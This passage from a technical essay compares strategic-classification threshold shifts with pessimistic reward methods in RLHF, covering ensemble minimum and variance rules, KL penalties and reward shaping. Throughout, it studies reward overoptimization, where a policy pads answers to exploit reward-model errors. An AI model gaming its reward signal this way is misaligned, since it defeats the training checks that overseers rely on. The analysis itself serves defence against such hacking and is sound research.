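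At β = 0.02, all three conservative rules rank Answer A first, but the variance rule lowers padded B's reward too far. It gives B a reward of 0.45, which no weighted average of the ten scores could produce because no member scored B below 0.50. In this example, the variance rule puts B's reward below every member's score whenever β is less than 0.025. Hahami and colleagues divide by nine instead of ten when they estimate a variance from ten members, which would lower B's reward at β = 0.02 to 0.42.

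Because of the overshoot, the variance rule can also lower the reward when scores rise. If the eight high scores rise from 0.75 to 0.80 and the two low ones don't change, the mean rises to 0.74, but the variance rises to 0.0144, and the reward at β = 0.02 falls from 0.45 to 0.38. Under the exact formula, a higher score from any member always raises the reward.

Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles, because the shape of p is hard to estimate from a few members. Even the variance is hard to estimate, with a typical error of 71% for an ensemble of five. However, the example suggests that the rule is a reasonable approximation only while the deduction is small compared with the spread of the scores. At β = 1, the rule and the exact formula both give 0.695 to three decimal places.

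### What conservative rules achieved in experiments

Coste and colleagues ran the first systematic test of ensembles against overoptimization in language models. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold standard. This gold-standard model labeled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and in some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. They then trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds.

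In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, all three ensemble rules beat the average single reward model. With 44-million-parameter reward models, the final gold score improved by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. The minimum and variance rules showed no overoptimization, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reward training. With proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard training algorithm at the time, the minimum and the variance rule reduced it but did not eliminate it on their own. Adding a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, prevented it without notably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent overoptimization, and this larger penalty considerably lowered its final gold score.

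Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the reward models disagreed about the policy's responses. With noisy labels, the variance grew about 2.5-fold during training on the mean and about 20% under the variance rule. Training on the mean therefore led the policy toward responses the reward models disagreed about, and the variance deduction largely prevented this.

Coste and colleagues used λ = 0.1 in that comparison, but the formula from Hahami and colleagues gives λ = 1/(2 · 0.01) = 50 for a KL coefficient of β = 0.01, which is 500 times as large. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely chosen λ may compensate for variance estimates that do not match the real uncertainty. If so, tying λ to β removes a tuning step only for developers whose variance estimates are already reliable.

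Later experiments give conflicting results on whether a conservative reward still needs a KL penalty. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tuned the reward model itself to be pessimistic, and the policy then performed better without the penalty.

Banerjee and colleagues instead left the reward unchanged and multiplied the KL penalty for each response by the variance of its score, which penalizes moving probability toward doubtful responses more heavily. They trained 80 policies with this method and 80 with ordinary PPO for each of seven pairings of a language model with a source of rewards. For GPT-2 with an ensemble of ten reward models, the share of policies that ended up worse than the reference policy fell from 29% to 5%. The average reward did not change significantly in any pairing. In the other six pairings, the researchers drew the errors at random from intervals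 that a language model supplied, so those results provide little evidence about systematic errors that a policy could learn to exploit.

No single rule is best across the newest comparisons. Barla and colleagues applied the minimum to DPO by splitting the preference data into separate parts, training one policy on each, and favoring responses to which every policy gave a reasonable probability. Win rates against the starting model rose and then leveled off instead of falling. At its best, the method won 76.1% of comparisons with Llama-3.1-8B, while two other pessimistic versions of DPO won 70.7% and 69.7%. With Mistral-7B, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. Adding policies did not always help, because each one then learned from less data.

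A broader form of pessimism performed worse than ordinary PPO, which uses none. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared training methods by the highest gold reward they reached on new prompts. PPO reached 1.20, while a method that values each policy by the worst reward function within a fixed distance of the learned one reached only 0.79. Their own method, which minimizes worst-case regret, reached 1.43. Regret is the gap between the chosen policy and the best policy under the same reward function.

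Maximizing worst-case value and minimizing worst-case regret can lead to different policies. Suppose two responses score 0.70 and 0.60, and the errors in these scores may total 0.20. The formulas of Wang and colleagues imply that the policy with the best worst-case value chooses each response half the time, ignoring their ranking, while the policy with the lowest worst-case regret chooses the higher-scoring response 75% of the time. Both methods allow the same error for every response, however reliably the reward model scores it. The low result of 0.79 is therefore stronger evidence against blanket pessimism than against rules that single out doubtful responses.

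*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) argues that conservative training on a fixed data set can amplify reward hacking when the model later trains on its own fresh responses. According to the paper, this later stage maximizes the ensemble's mean score, and the policy quickly finds responses that some members score too highly but others do not.

Afrin and Shihab compared six rules, including the mean, the minimum and a variance-type penalty. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each grade-school math problem, and each rule used the scores of five reward models to pick one. Every rule picked a correct answer for between 7.5% and 10.8% of the 120 test problems, and none differed reliably from the plain mean. Using all five reward models beat using one by 2.8 percentage points on average. The test could not have detected small differences between rules, since the language model solved only 3% of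 problems per attempt and only 41% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32. It also involved choosing among finished answers, whereas Coste and colleagues found that the mean failed under much heavier search, with thousands of answers per prompt and noisy labels.

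## When the two corrections are the same rule

Raising the threshold and lowering the score are the same rule if Jury judges each subject separately and subtracts the reach from every score. They differ when the score is used to rank responses against each other, as in reward training.

### The worst original behind a score

The exact case follows from a short derivation that uses only the assumptions of the admissions game.

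1. Jury sees a submitted score, x′. Nobody pays for a rise larger than the reach, d, so the subject's true score lies somewhere between x′ − d and x′.
2. Suppose Jury judges each submission by the worst original that could have produced it. She then accepts only if x′ − d ≥ τ0.
3. Adding d to both sides gives x′ ≥ τ0 + d.

Step 2 compares a conservative score with the true standard, and step 3 compares the submitted score with the raised threshold. Both give the same verdict on every submission, so subjects face the same choice and respond in the same way, and the accepted set is the same. The two steps are therefore one rule written in two ways, which is a definitional identity on Garrido-Merchán's scale.

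In the running example, applicant A can submit a score of 0.75. The lowest original score that could produce it is 0.55, so A is accepted. Applicant B can submit at most 0.70, which could come from an original score as low as 0.50, so B is rejected.

Step 2 has the same form as the pessimistic method of Zhu and colleagues. Their method values a policy using the least favorable weights consistent with the data, while Jury uses the least favorable original that the manipulation cost allows.

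Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2024), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, prove a version for many features. The paper is mainly about designers who have the wrong cost function, but an appendix covers those who have the right one. A linear rule accepts subjects whose weighted score reaches some bar. If the designer raises the bar by the reach, every subject gets the verdict that the original rule would have given their true features, for the same reason as with a single score. So if the original rule misjudges 8% of honest subjects, the shifted rule misjudges exactly 8% of subjects who game. The proof depends only on the largest rise in score that a subject would find worthwhile, not on the whole cost function.

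The worst-original rule is also the most accurate rule in these cases because everyone has the same reach. In general, it guarantees only that no undeserving subject is accepted. If a Jury cannot tell apart the two earlier groups, with reaches of 0.20 and 0.10, it has to assume a reach of 0.20 and publish a threshold of 0.75, even if the second group is so large that a lower threshold would produce fewer errors.

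The gap can be wider when costs follow no simple pattern. Suppose ten subjects' costs would let them all move to the same set of features, and nine of the ten deserve acceptance. The worst-original rule rejects those features because of the tenth subject, while the most accurate rule may well accept them. Computational complexity also prevents the two rules from always agreeing. If Jury knows the costs and the correct verdicts, she can quickly apply the worst-original rule by checking, for each set of features, which subjects could move there. But Hardt and colleagues proved that finding even a nearly optimal classifier is NP-hard.

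### The same verdicts, but not the same beliefs

The reduced score x′ − d leads to the right verdict, but it is a poor estimate of quality. With a published threshold of 0.75, the submitted scores look like this:

| True quality | Submitted score | Reduced score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.55 | Same as true quality | 0.20 below true quality | Reject |
| 0.55 to 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.55 | Accept |
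| Above 0.75 | Same as true quality | 0.20 below true quality | Accept |

Everyone who starts between 0.55 and 0.75 moves up to the bar and no further, so nobody submits a score in that range. An applicant who submits 0.90 therefore has a true quality of 0.90, and the reduced score of 0.70 is too low. Applicants at the bar get a reduced score of 0.55, which is also too low for most of them. If their true qualities are evenly spread, they average 0.65, and only the weakest applicant is at 0.55.

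None of this affects admission, since Jury only needs to know whether each applicant meets the standard. But if she used the reduced scores to set the size of scholarships, the applicant with 0.90 would get too little, and applicants above the standard would now have a reason to pad. The two corrections are equivalent only when the score is used to accept or reject.

### Several thresholds and the minimum of an ensemble

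The same identity holds for several scores at once. When subjects have several routes to gaming, Jury can limit herself to rules that set a threshold for each cost and require applicants to meet all of them. A developer with an ensemble can take the minimum score, one of the rules that Coste and colleagues tested. If R1, …, Rk are the scores that the ensemble's members give a response, then

min(R1, …, Rk) ≥ t exactly when R1 ≥ t, R2 ≥ t, …, and Rk ≥ t

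The minimum score meets a shared threshold if and only if every member's score meets it. If the thresholds differ, the developer can subtract each member's threshold from its score and require the smallest difference to be at least zero.

Eight of the ten reward models in the previous section scored the padded Answer B at 0.75, and two scored it at 0.50. With a threshold of 0.55, B passes if we use the mean score of 0.70. It fails if we use the minimum score, or if we require a score of at least 0.55 from every model. Answer A passes under all three rules because every model scores it at 0.60.

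This match requires the members' scores to share a zero point, and scores learned from comparisons do not have one. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, explain that comparisons determine a reward only up to a constant, which can differ from prompt to prompt. If two members settle on different constants, their minimum is meaningless. For example:

| | Answer A | Padded B | Higher score |
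|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 | B |
| Member 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | A |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.50 | A |
| Member 2 with 0.30 added | 0.90 | 0.80 | A |
| New minimum | 0.60 | 0.70 | B |

Adding 0.30 to both of Member 2's scores doesn't change its preference for A, but B now has the higher minimum score. Raising Member 2's threshold by 0.30 would restore the original verdicts, but the developer would need to know the right correction for every prompt.

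Eisenstein and colleagues deal with the problem during training by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair of responses, which pulls every member's scores toward a common zero. Reward models trained on absolute labels, such as whether a summary is factual, do not need this correction. Even with a common zero, the minimum did worse overall in their experiments than the mean, the median, or the mean minus one standard deviation.

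A rule with many thresholds can also be weaker than it looks. In the game with two agencies, applicants could get in by starting close enough to any one threshold. Similarly, taking the lowest score in an ensemble offers little protection if one easy change raises every member's score.

### Why a constant deduction does nothing in training

Jury compares each applicant with a bar. Reward training has no bar and compares responses only with each other. If the developer deducts the same d from every response, the best policy becomes

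π ∝ π_ref · exp((r − d)/β) = exp(−d/β) · π_ref · exp(r/β)

Rafailov and colleagues proved that the factor exp(−d/β) cancels against Z(x). Deducting different amounts on different prompts, such as 0.20 on one and 5 on another, would not change the best policy either.

We can apply this to the padded answer in the running example, where the reference policy still produces each answer half the time and β is still 0.1.

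| | Answer A as written | Padded B | Share of padded B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.60 | 0.70 | 73% |
| 0.20 off both | 0.40 | 0.50 | 73% |
| 0.20 off B only | 0.60 | 0.50 | 27% |

Subtracting the reach from both scores leaves B ahead of an honest A by the same 0.10, but subtracting it from B's score alone reverses the order. Subtracting a constant from every score also doesn't change which response best-of-n sampling selects, since the highest-scoring response stays the highest.

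Deducting the same amount from every score does not change the ranking. If answers A and B are both padded as far as possible, they score 0.80 and 0.70, and the ranking is already right. If only B is padded, the ranking is wrong, and the deduction cannot correct it.

A classifier avoids this problem because the true standard stays fixed when the scores fall. Lower scores affect training only if the developer has something similar: a step that accepts or rejects responses, an option to decline whose score does not fall with the others, or deductions that differ between responses.

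### An option to decline

Suppose the model may decline to answer, and declining earns a fixed reward equal to the true standard, 0.55. The developer can guard against padding by raising that reward by the reach of 0.20, to 0.75, which amounts to raising the bar. Alternatively, the developer can leave it at 0.55 and subtract 0.20 from the reward for every answer.

These two sets of rewards differ by exactly 0.20 on every response, including the one that declines, so by the result of Rafailov and colleagues they produce the same best policy for any value of β. The constant deduction is therefore equivalent here to a raised threshold, because of the same cancellation that made it useless earlier.

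If the reference policy declines half the time and otherwise gives one particular answer with score s, the probability of answering becomes

1 / (1 + exp(−(s − d − τ0)/β))

This is a soft threshold. The probability is one half when s equals the raised threshold, τ0 + d, and it changes more steeply around that point as β shrinks.

| The only answer available | Score | Answers at β = 0.1 | Answers at β = 0.02 |
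|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A as written | 0.60 | 18% | 0.06% |
| Padded B | 0.70 | 38% | 8% |
| A padded as far as possible | 0.80 | 62% | 92% |

Like the raised threshold, the policy mostly suppresses B, but it suppresses the honest A even more, and A gets through reliably only when padded. Applicants respond to a higher bar by padding, and they bear the burden themselves. A developer who applies the same rule to a language model trains it to pad its good answers.

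The option to decline also does not change how the answers rank against each other. Suppose the reference policy gives equal probability to A as written, padded B and declining, with β at 0.1. Taking 0.20 off both answers raises the probability of declining from 14% to 55%, but the model still produces padded B 2.7 times as often as A.

Some scoring rules already contain an option with a fixed score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating a confidence target, t, in a test's instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, which is 1 point at a target of 0.5 and 9 points at 0.9. A model that is right with probability p has an expected score of p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t) for answering. This is higher than the 0 for "I don't know" exactly when p is greater than t.

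Under this rule, deducting a constant from every answer, right or wrong, raises the confidence threshold above which answering is worthwhile. With a target of 0.5, a deduction of 0.2 points raises the threshold to 0.6. If the examiner also deducted 0.2 points for "I don't know," the threshold would return to 0.5.

The reference point in Zhu and colleagues' method can play a similar role. The method subtracts a vector v from the features of every response before computing the worst case. A response whose features equal v then has a value of exactly zero under any weights, so it has no deduction however little data there is. The method chooses another response over it only if the other response's worst-case value is above zero. In Zhu and colleagues' four-response example, Response 3 was this fallback, which is why the method did not choose the overrated Response 1. They suggest setting v to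 the most common feature vector in the data.

### Reward models that can reject every answer

A developer can also build the accept-or-reject step into the reward model. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, start from the fact that comparisons can show which of two responses is better but not whether either is acceptable. Best-of-n sampling may therefore return the least bad of many poor answers. They let the people who label the data reject all the responses on offer, and they fix the reward of that choice at zero. The probability that a labeler picks response i from a set is then

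exp(Ri) / (1 + exp(R1) + exp(R2) + …)

The 1 in the denominator represents the option of rejecting everything. A response's reward is now the log-odds that a labeler would choose it over rejection, and Rho and Lee count a response as acceptable if its reward is above zero. The reward already accounts for labelers' standards, which may vary from prompt to prompt, since people tolerate small errors more readily in a poem than in a factual answer. A developer who expects padding to add d to the reward could require R > d, or equivalently subtract d from every reward and keep the threshold at zero.

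In their experiments, ordinary best-of-n sampling returned more than twice as many unacceptable answers at n = 32 as at n = 1. Their method draws responses in small batches and checks after each batch whether it has found an acceptable answer. When tuned for reliability, it returned 70% fewer unacceptable answers than ordinary best-of-n. When tuned for speed, it stopped at the first acceptable answer and ran more than 22% faster on average in a test on movie reviews.

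Because the reward now has a meaningful zero, a constant error in it can change which responses pass. Suppose labelers see two responses per prompt and reject both 60% of the time. A developer might rebalance the training data so that the two responses and the rejection each win a third of the time. By Rho and Lee's formula, this adds log 3, about 1.10, to the reward of every response. The ranking does not change, so no test of how well the model ranks responses would reveal the error. But a response with a true reward of −1.0, which labelers would choose over rejection only 27% of the time, now scores 0.10 and passes. The developer has in effect lowered the threshold by 1.10 without meaning to.

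### A jury that can abstain

*When In Doubt, Abstain* combines an option to abstain with subjects who game their scores. True scores are spread evenly from −2 to 2, and subjects above 0 deserve acceptance. Jury keeps her classifier at the naive threshold of 0 but may abstain whenever a submitted score lies within T of it. She loses 1 for an error and c for an abstention. Subjects gain 1 from a firm acceptance and lose an amount proportional to the square of the distance they move their scores, so they all have the same reach, K.

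A subject who wants a firm acceptance has to reach T, so everyone between T − K and T moves to exactly T. The paper proves that if the penalty for abstaining is below 0.5 and K is below 2, the best choice is T = K. The naive threshold is 0, so Jury accepts only scores of at least τ0 + d and reaches the raised threshold without moving the classifier.

With K = 1.5 and c = 0.3, deserving subjects between 0 and 1.5 move to 1.5 and get in, while no undeserving subject can reach that point. Jury makes no errors, but she abstains on undeserving subjects between −1.5 and 0. Her average loss is 0.11 per subject, compared with 0.38 if she could not abstain.

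When the penalty for abstaining exceeds 0.5, the best T falls to K/2. Lowering T by 0.01 means accepting undeserving subjects from a range of scores 0.01 wide, but it also narrows the range on which Jury abstains by 0.02, because that range shrinks at both ends. This is worthwhile if the penalty for two abstentions exceeds the penalty for one error. Jury then applies only half of the threshold shift and accepts some subjects she knows are undeserving.

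All of the loss in this example comes from requiring the band to be symmetric. The paper also proves that Jury can treat scores below the naive bar as if nobody gamed. Here, everyone who submits such a score is undeserving, so she can reject them. If she abstained only between 0 and K, her loss would be zero, the same as with a raised threshold. Abstention helps because it moves the bar for acceptance, so a Jury free to move the classifier itself would not need it.

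Abstention does not reduce the total amount of gaming in the example either. Undeserving subjects move up to 0 without it, whereas with it they stay put and deserving subjects move up to 1.5, and the average move across the whole population is 0.28 in both cases. When the reach is longer, abstention can even increase gaming by undeserving subjects. At K = 3 and a low cost of abstaining, the share of undeserving subjects who get in falls from all to half, but that half has to move further, so the undeserving subjects' contribution to the average move rises from 0.50 to 0.63.

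### What sets the size of each correction

Reward pessimism usually deducts different amounts from different responses, as Coste and colleagues' variance rule does, and this can change a ranking even when there is no option to decline. Such a deduction can stand in for a threshold shift only if it is large for the responses whose scores gaming has inflated. This can be checked for linear scores, where both corrections have exact formulas.

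Suppose Jury scores features x by the weighted sum w·x, and a change δ in the features costs √(δᵀMδ), where the matrix M holds the prices. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld show that the largest rise in score a subject will pay for, and so the right threshold shift, is

shift = u · √(wᵀM⁻¹w)

The square root is the *dual norm* of w, the largest rise in score that one unit of cost can produce. The earlier formula from Shrivastava and colleagues, u · max(wi/αi), is the same quantity when costs are summed across features.

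For a response with features φ, the lower confidence bound of Zhu and colleagues makes the deduction

deduction = f · √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ)

Here f is the radius of the confidence set, and Σ records how thoroughly the comparisons tested each feature. (Features are measured from the reference point, and the policy gives a single response.)

Both formulas solve a worst-case problem, and the algebra is the same with the features and the weights exchanged. Jury knows the weights but not the original features, so she looks for the worst original x′ − δ that a subject could have afforded to change into x′. The reward developer knows the features of a response but not the true weights, and looks for the worst weights θ that fit the data:

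- lowest w·(x′ − δ) over affordable δ = w·x′ − shift
- lowest θ·φ over plausible θ = θ̂·φ − deduction

The shift is the same for every subject and depends on how hard gaming is, while the deduction varies with the response because it depends on what the data cover. Because f falls in proportion to 1/√n, four times as many comparisons of the same kind would halve the deduction but not change the shift.

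An example with two features, correctness and length, shows how much the two corrections can differ. The score gives correctness a weight of 1 and length a weight of 0.5, and acceptance is worth u = 1. M has 100 and 0.25 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so adding a unit of apparent correctness subtracts 10 from the payoff, and adding a unit of length subtracts 0.5. To keep the numbers simple, let Σ sum the comparisons instead of averaging them, so the radius can stay at f = 1 while Σ grows with the data. The diagonal entries of Σ are 25 for correctness and 10,000 for length. The response has one unit of each feature, φ = (1, 1).

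| | From correctness alone | From length alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold shift | √(1²/100) = 0.100 | √(0.5²/0.25) = 1.000 | 1.005 |
| Deduction | √(1²/25) = 0.200 | √(1²/10,000) = 0.010 | 0.200 |

The shift comes almost entirely from length, which is easy to change, and the deduction almost entirely from correctness, about which the developer has little data.

Suppose someone pads the response with two more units of length. This lowers their payoff by 1, exactly the value of acceptance, and raises the score from 1.5 to 2.5. The deduction rises only from 0.200 to 0.202, so the conservative reward goes from 1.300 to 2.298. Pessimism removes about 0.2% of the gain from padding, whereas a threshold raised by 1.005 would have offset the whole gain.

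The deduction would discourage padding if the developer knew less about length. With an entry of 1 in Σ instead of 10,000, the conservative reward would be 0.48 for the original response and −0.51 for the padded one. If the developer then collected more comparisons that involve length, the padded response would eventually score higher again.

A feature can therefore be well measured and still easy to game. Ten thousand comparisons may show very precisely how much raters prefer longer answers, perhaps because the longer answers they saw contained more content, but they don't show that padding an answer improves it. This is consistent with the guarantee that Zhu and colleagues prove, which takes the raters' reward as the true reward. By that standard, the padded answer is better. Jury's problem arises when the raters' reward differs from the true reward.

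The two corrections would agree in this setting if the easiest features to change were also the ones that the data contained little evidence about. There is some reason to expect the opposite, because writers vary easy features such as length all the time, so ordinary comparisons contain plenty of evidence about them. The deduction is therefore likely to be small where the threshold shift is large.

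## Who moves first, and which reward the designer should publish

The threshold shift and the conservative reward both guard against a worst case, but the players move in opposite orders. In strategic classification, the designer moves first. In Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic method, the developer first chooses a policy, and an imagined adversary then picks the plausible reward under which that policy does worst.

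| | First move | Second move | Aim of the second player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic classification | Designer publishes a classifier | Subject changes their features | Acceptance at low cost |
| Reward pessimism | Developer chooses a policy | Imagined adversary chooses a plausible reward | The lowest value for that policy |
| Reward training | Designer publishes a reward | Optimizer adjusts the policy | High reward, minus the KL penalty |

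Reward training has the same order of moves as the classifier game, and the reward designer moves first. A developer who trains on a worst-case reward takes a reward from the second game and uses it in the third, which is safe only if the order of moves doesn't matter.

### When the order makes no difference

Moving second is never worse in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, because the second player already knows the first player's choice. If V(π, r) is the average reward of policy π under reward r, then

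max over π of min over r of V(π, r) ≤ min over r of max over π of V(π, r)

In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) note that the two sides are equal exactly when the game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing its choice alone.

In the earlier example, one reward model scored a pair of responses 1 and 0, and the other scored them 0 and 1. If the policy moves first, its best strategy is to give each response half the time, which earns 0.5. If the adversary moves first and must choose one of the two rewards, the policy gives the response that scores 1, so the order matters. But if the adversary may also choose any weighted average of the two rewards, it chooses the equal-weight average, which scores both responses 0.5. The policy then earns 0.5 in either order.

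Equal values do not guarantee equal policies. Mixing responses does not increase the even reward, so a policy that maximizes it may give the first response every time, and its worst-case value is then 0.

A KL penalty removes this ambiguity because each reward then has only one best policy. Suppose the reference policy gives the first response 90% of the time and β is 0.1. The published reward, which is the worst average of the two rewards, is now 0.39 for the first response and 0.61 for the second. This gap is just large enough to offset the reference policy's bias toward the first response, so the penalized policy that best responds to the published reward gives each response exactly half the time. A developer moving first would choose the same policy.

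Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) prove a general version in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*. Their adversary chooses a reward model from a given class to minimize the policy's reward relative to a baseline, such as the preferred responses in the data, with a penalty for models that predict the human comparisons badly. Under regularity conditions on the class, the value is the same whichever player moves first, and the KL-penalized best policy for the adversary's reward also solves the original problem. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) proves a similar equivalence for a different robust objective.

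Reversing the order is useful in practice because it removes the adversary. Once the reward r is fixed, the best policy π_r has the closed form from the first section. Its average reward minus the KL penalty is β·log Z, and rearranging the closed form gives r = β·log(π_r/π_ref) + β·log Z. Subtracting the baseline's average reward leaves

β·log Z − E_base[r] = −β·E_base[log π_r] + constant

The adversary tries to make this quantity small, so it favors the reward whose best policy gives the baseline responses high probability. The developer can therefore skip the reward model and train the policy jointly on the DPO loss for the comparisons and an ordinary imitation loss for the baseline responses.

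Liu and colleagues illustrate the benefit of the second loss with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The data contain a single comparison, in which the first response beat the second. Any policy that never gives the second response minimizes the DPO loss, even if it gives the third response half the time. The second loss, which trains the policy to imitate the preferred response, rules this out. In their experiments with two series of chat models, adding this imitation loss gave better results than DPO alone.

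### The adversary inside the KL penalty

Ordinary reward training already contains an adversary of this kind. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that a policy trained with a KL penalty is hedging against someone who may change its rewards within a budget. (They write the penalty coefficient as 1/β instead of β.) If the adversary takes Δ(y) off the reward of response y, the budget is

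E_ref[exp(Δ/β)] ≤ 1

where the average is over responses from the reference policy. The budget forces a trade: the adversary can lower the reward of some responses only if it raises the reward of others.

A short argument gives the most damage the adversary can do to a policy π. The logarithm is concave, so

E_π[Δ/β − log(π/π_ref)] ≤ log E_ref[exp(Δ/β)] ≤ 0

The average loss E_π[Δ] is therefore at most β·KL(π ‖ π_ref). The adversary achieves exactly that loss with

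Δ = β·log(π/π_ref)

Maximizing E[r] − β·KL is the same as maximizing the average reward after the adversary has changed the rewards to make that average as low as it can. The adversary lowers the reward most for the responses whose probability training has raised the most, and it raises the reward for responses that training has made less likely.

At the optimum this has an odd consequence. The best policy is π_ref·exp(r/β)/Z, so its worst-case perturbation is Δ = r − β·log Z, and the perturbed reward is

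r − Δ = β·log Z

which is the same for every response. The running example, with β at 0.1, shows this in numbers.

| | Answer A as written | Padded B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.600 | 0.700 |
| Reference probability | 50% | 50% |
| Trained probability | 27% | 73% |
| Amount the adversary takes off | −0.062 | 0.038 |
| Perturbed reward | 0.662 | 0.662 |

This worst-case reward measures how much a particular policy could lose, but it is the same for both answers, so it doesn't show which one to prefer. If a developer computed it once and published it as a conservative reward, a policy that simply maximizes reward would be indifferent between the two answers and might produce padded B every time. A policy trained on it with the KL penalty still in place would return to the reference policy, as if no training had happened.

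Brekelmans and colleagues note that indifference is a familiar property of Nash equilibria and that it fails for policies that are not optimal. They also confirm the indifference in a small simulation where an agent earns 5 for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping into water. Next to the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for stepping toward it and raises the reward for stepping toward the water, until every move looks equally good.

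The adversary also gives the penalty a narrow guarantee. Under any change of rewards within the budget, the policy's average reward is at least the value of the penalized objective, here 0.662. Padding is not within the budget. The correct rewards are 0.60 for A and 0.50 for B, so the correction takes 0.20 off B and nothing off A. The budget formula then gives 0.5·exp(0) + 0.5·exp(2) ≈ 4.2 instead of 1, and the policy's true average quality is 0.527, which is below 0.662. Changing β would not help, because no value of β allows one reward to fall without another rising. The budget depends only on β and the reference policy, so it is no larger for responses on which the reward model is unreliable.

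### A worst-case reward that stays useful

One method does publish a worst-case reward and trains a policy on it with no KL penalty at all. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* starts from an ordinary reward model and fine-tunes it to minimize the sum of two terms:

- the average reward of a best-of-n policy that uses this same reward model to choose, minus the average reward of a reference policy
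- a weight times the error in predicting the human comparisons

The first term alone would produce the flat reward again. If best-of-n draws its candidates from the reference policy, it can't score below that policy on the reward it selects by. The lowest possible gap is then zero, and a constant reward achieves it. The second term prevents this because a constant reward gives each response in a comparison a one-half probability of being preferred, which fits the data badly. The fine-tuned model therefore keeps the differences that the comparisons support and lowers high scores that they don't support.

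On a Reddit summarization task, best-of-n sampling beat human-written summaries 32.0% of the time with the original reward model and 39.2% of the time with the pessimistic one. A policy trained with PPO on the pessimistic reward moved far from the reference policy and still performed well. The proof behind the method is more limited, because it compares best-of-n policies only with one another, and only with those whose responses the data cover. But the result shows that indifference is not inevitable when the adversary has to respect evidence about particular responses, a constraint that the adversary inside the KL penalty does not face.

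### The best reward for a penalized follower

So far the designer has been guarding against errors in the reward. The classifier game suggests a different problem, which is how the designer should choose a reward to publish when she knows what each response is worth and how the follower will react.

In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang and colleagues solve this problem for a language model that best responds under a KL penalty. The designer knows the user's utility u(y) for every response y. She can publish any reward between 0 and a fixed cap, and wants the one that gives the highest average utility once the model has adapted to it. Publishing u itself is usually not the best choice, because the penalty keeps the model too close to the reference policy.

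Their proof rests on how the model reacts to a small change in one reward:

change in average utility per unit of r(y) = π(y) · (u(y) − average utility) / β

Raising the reward of a response helps the user if the response is better than what the user gets on average, and hurts if it is worse. The designer should therefore set the reward to the cap for every better response and to 0 for every worse one. This makes the best reward a threshold rule, with the threshold at the average utility the user ends up with.

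The bar appears on both sides of this condition, since it determines the policy and the policy determines the average utility. Wang and colleagues prove that exactly one bar satisfies it. To test a candidate, the designer multiplies the reference probability of every response at or above the bar by exp(cap/β), rescales the probabilities to sum to one, and computes the average utility. The bar must go up if the result is higher than the candidate and down if it is lower. A sample of responses from the reference policy is enough for a good approximation.

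In their example, the reference policy gives a left-leaning answer to a political question 90% of the time and a neutral answer 10% of the time. The user values the left-leaning answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2, and β is 1.

| Published rewards | Share of neutral answers | Average utility | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (the true utilities) | 23% | 1.23 | 0.07 |
| 0 and 3 | 69% | 1.69 | 1.00 |
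| 0 and 4 | 86% | 1.86 | 1.58 |

With only two responses, however, a smaller β can do anything a threshold rule can. Rewards of 0 and 3 have the same effect as the true utilities with β lowered to one third.

With three possible answers, giving the full reward to every answer above a utility bar and nothing to the rest differs from stretching the true utilities evenly from 0 to the cap. Suppose the reference policy gives a poor answer 60% of the time, a fair one 30% and an excellent one 10%, with utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and keep β at 1. With a cap of 1, the best bar is 0.81, so the fair and excellent answers both get the full reward. With a cap of 3, the best bar is 1.48, so the fair answer gets nothing. The switch comes at a cap of log 6, about 1.79. The best bar equals the average utility it produces. Stretching the true utilities would produce averages of 0.76 and 1.36 instead, which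 are both lower.

The threshold rule does best here because the problem limits the size of the reward. If the problem instead limited how far the policy moves, the true utilities would do better. The closed form from the first section shows that training on them gives the highest average utility available at whatever KL divergence it reaches. In the three-answer example, the threshold rule with a cap of 3 reaches a utility of 1.48 at a divergence of 1.00, while the true utilities with β lowered to 0.57 reach the same utility at a divergence of 0.87. Wang and colleagues justify the cap as protection against reward hacking, and they prove that it limits the divergence. But a designer who wants to limit divergence and can adjust β freely would do better to publish the true utilities.

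### How this bar differs from a raised threshold

The best bar rises when the follower responds more strongly, which happens when the cap goes up or β goes down. The same is true in strategic classification, where the best published threshold, τ0 + u/α, rises as acceptance becomes more valuable or gaming becomes easier.

The reasons differ, though. An admissions office raises its threshold because applicants can inflate their scores, and the higher threshold restores the original standard. In the language model's game, the designer sees the true utility of every response, so there is no inflation to correct. She raises the threshold because the model now produces better answers on average, so an answer has to be better to be worth encouraging.

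The rule also exaggerates differences, whereas reward pessimism discounts the scores that are in doubt. If the designer's utility function is wrong, this exaggeration makes the error worse. Suppose she takes the reward model's scores in the running example as utilities, so that padded B is worth 0.70 and Answer A 0.60. The bar falls between them, so padded B gets the full reward. With a cap of 0.30 and β at 0.1, the policy produces padded B 95% of the time, compared with 73% when she publishes the scores as they are. If she knew the true qualities, the policy would produce Answer A 95% of the time under the same rule.

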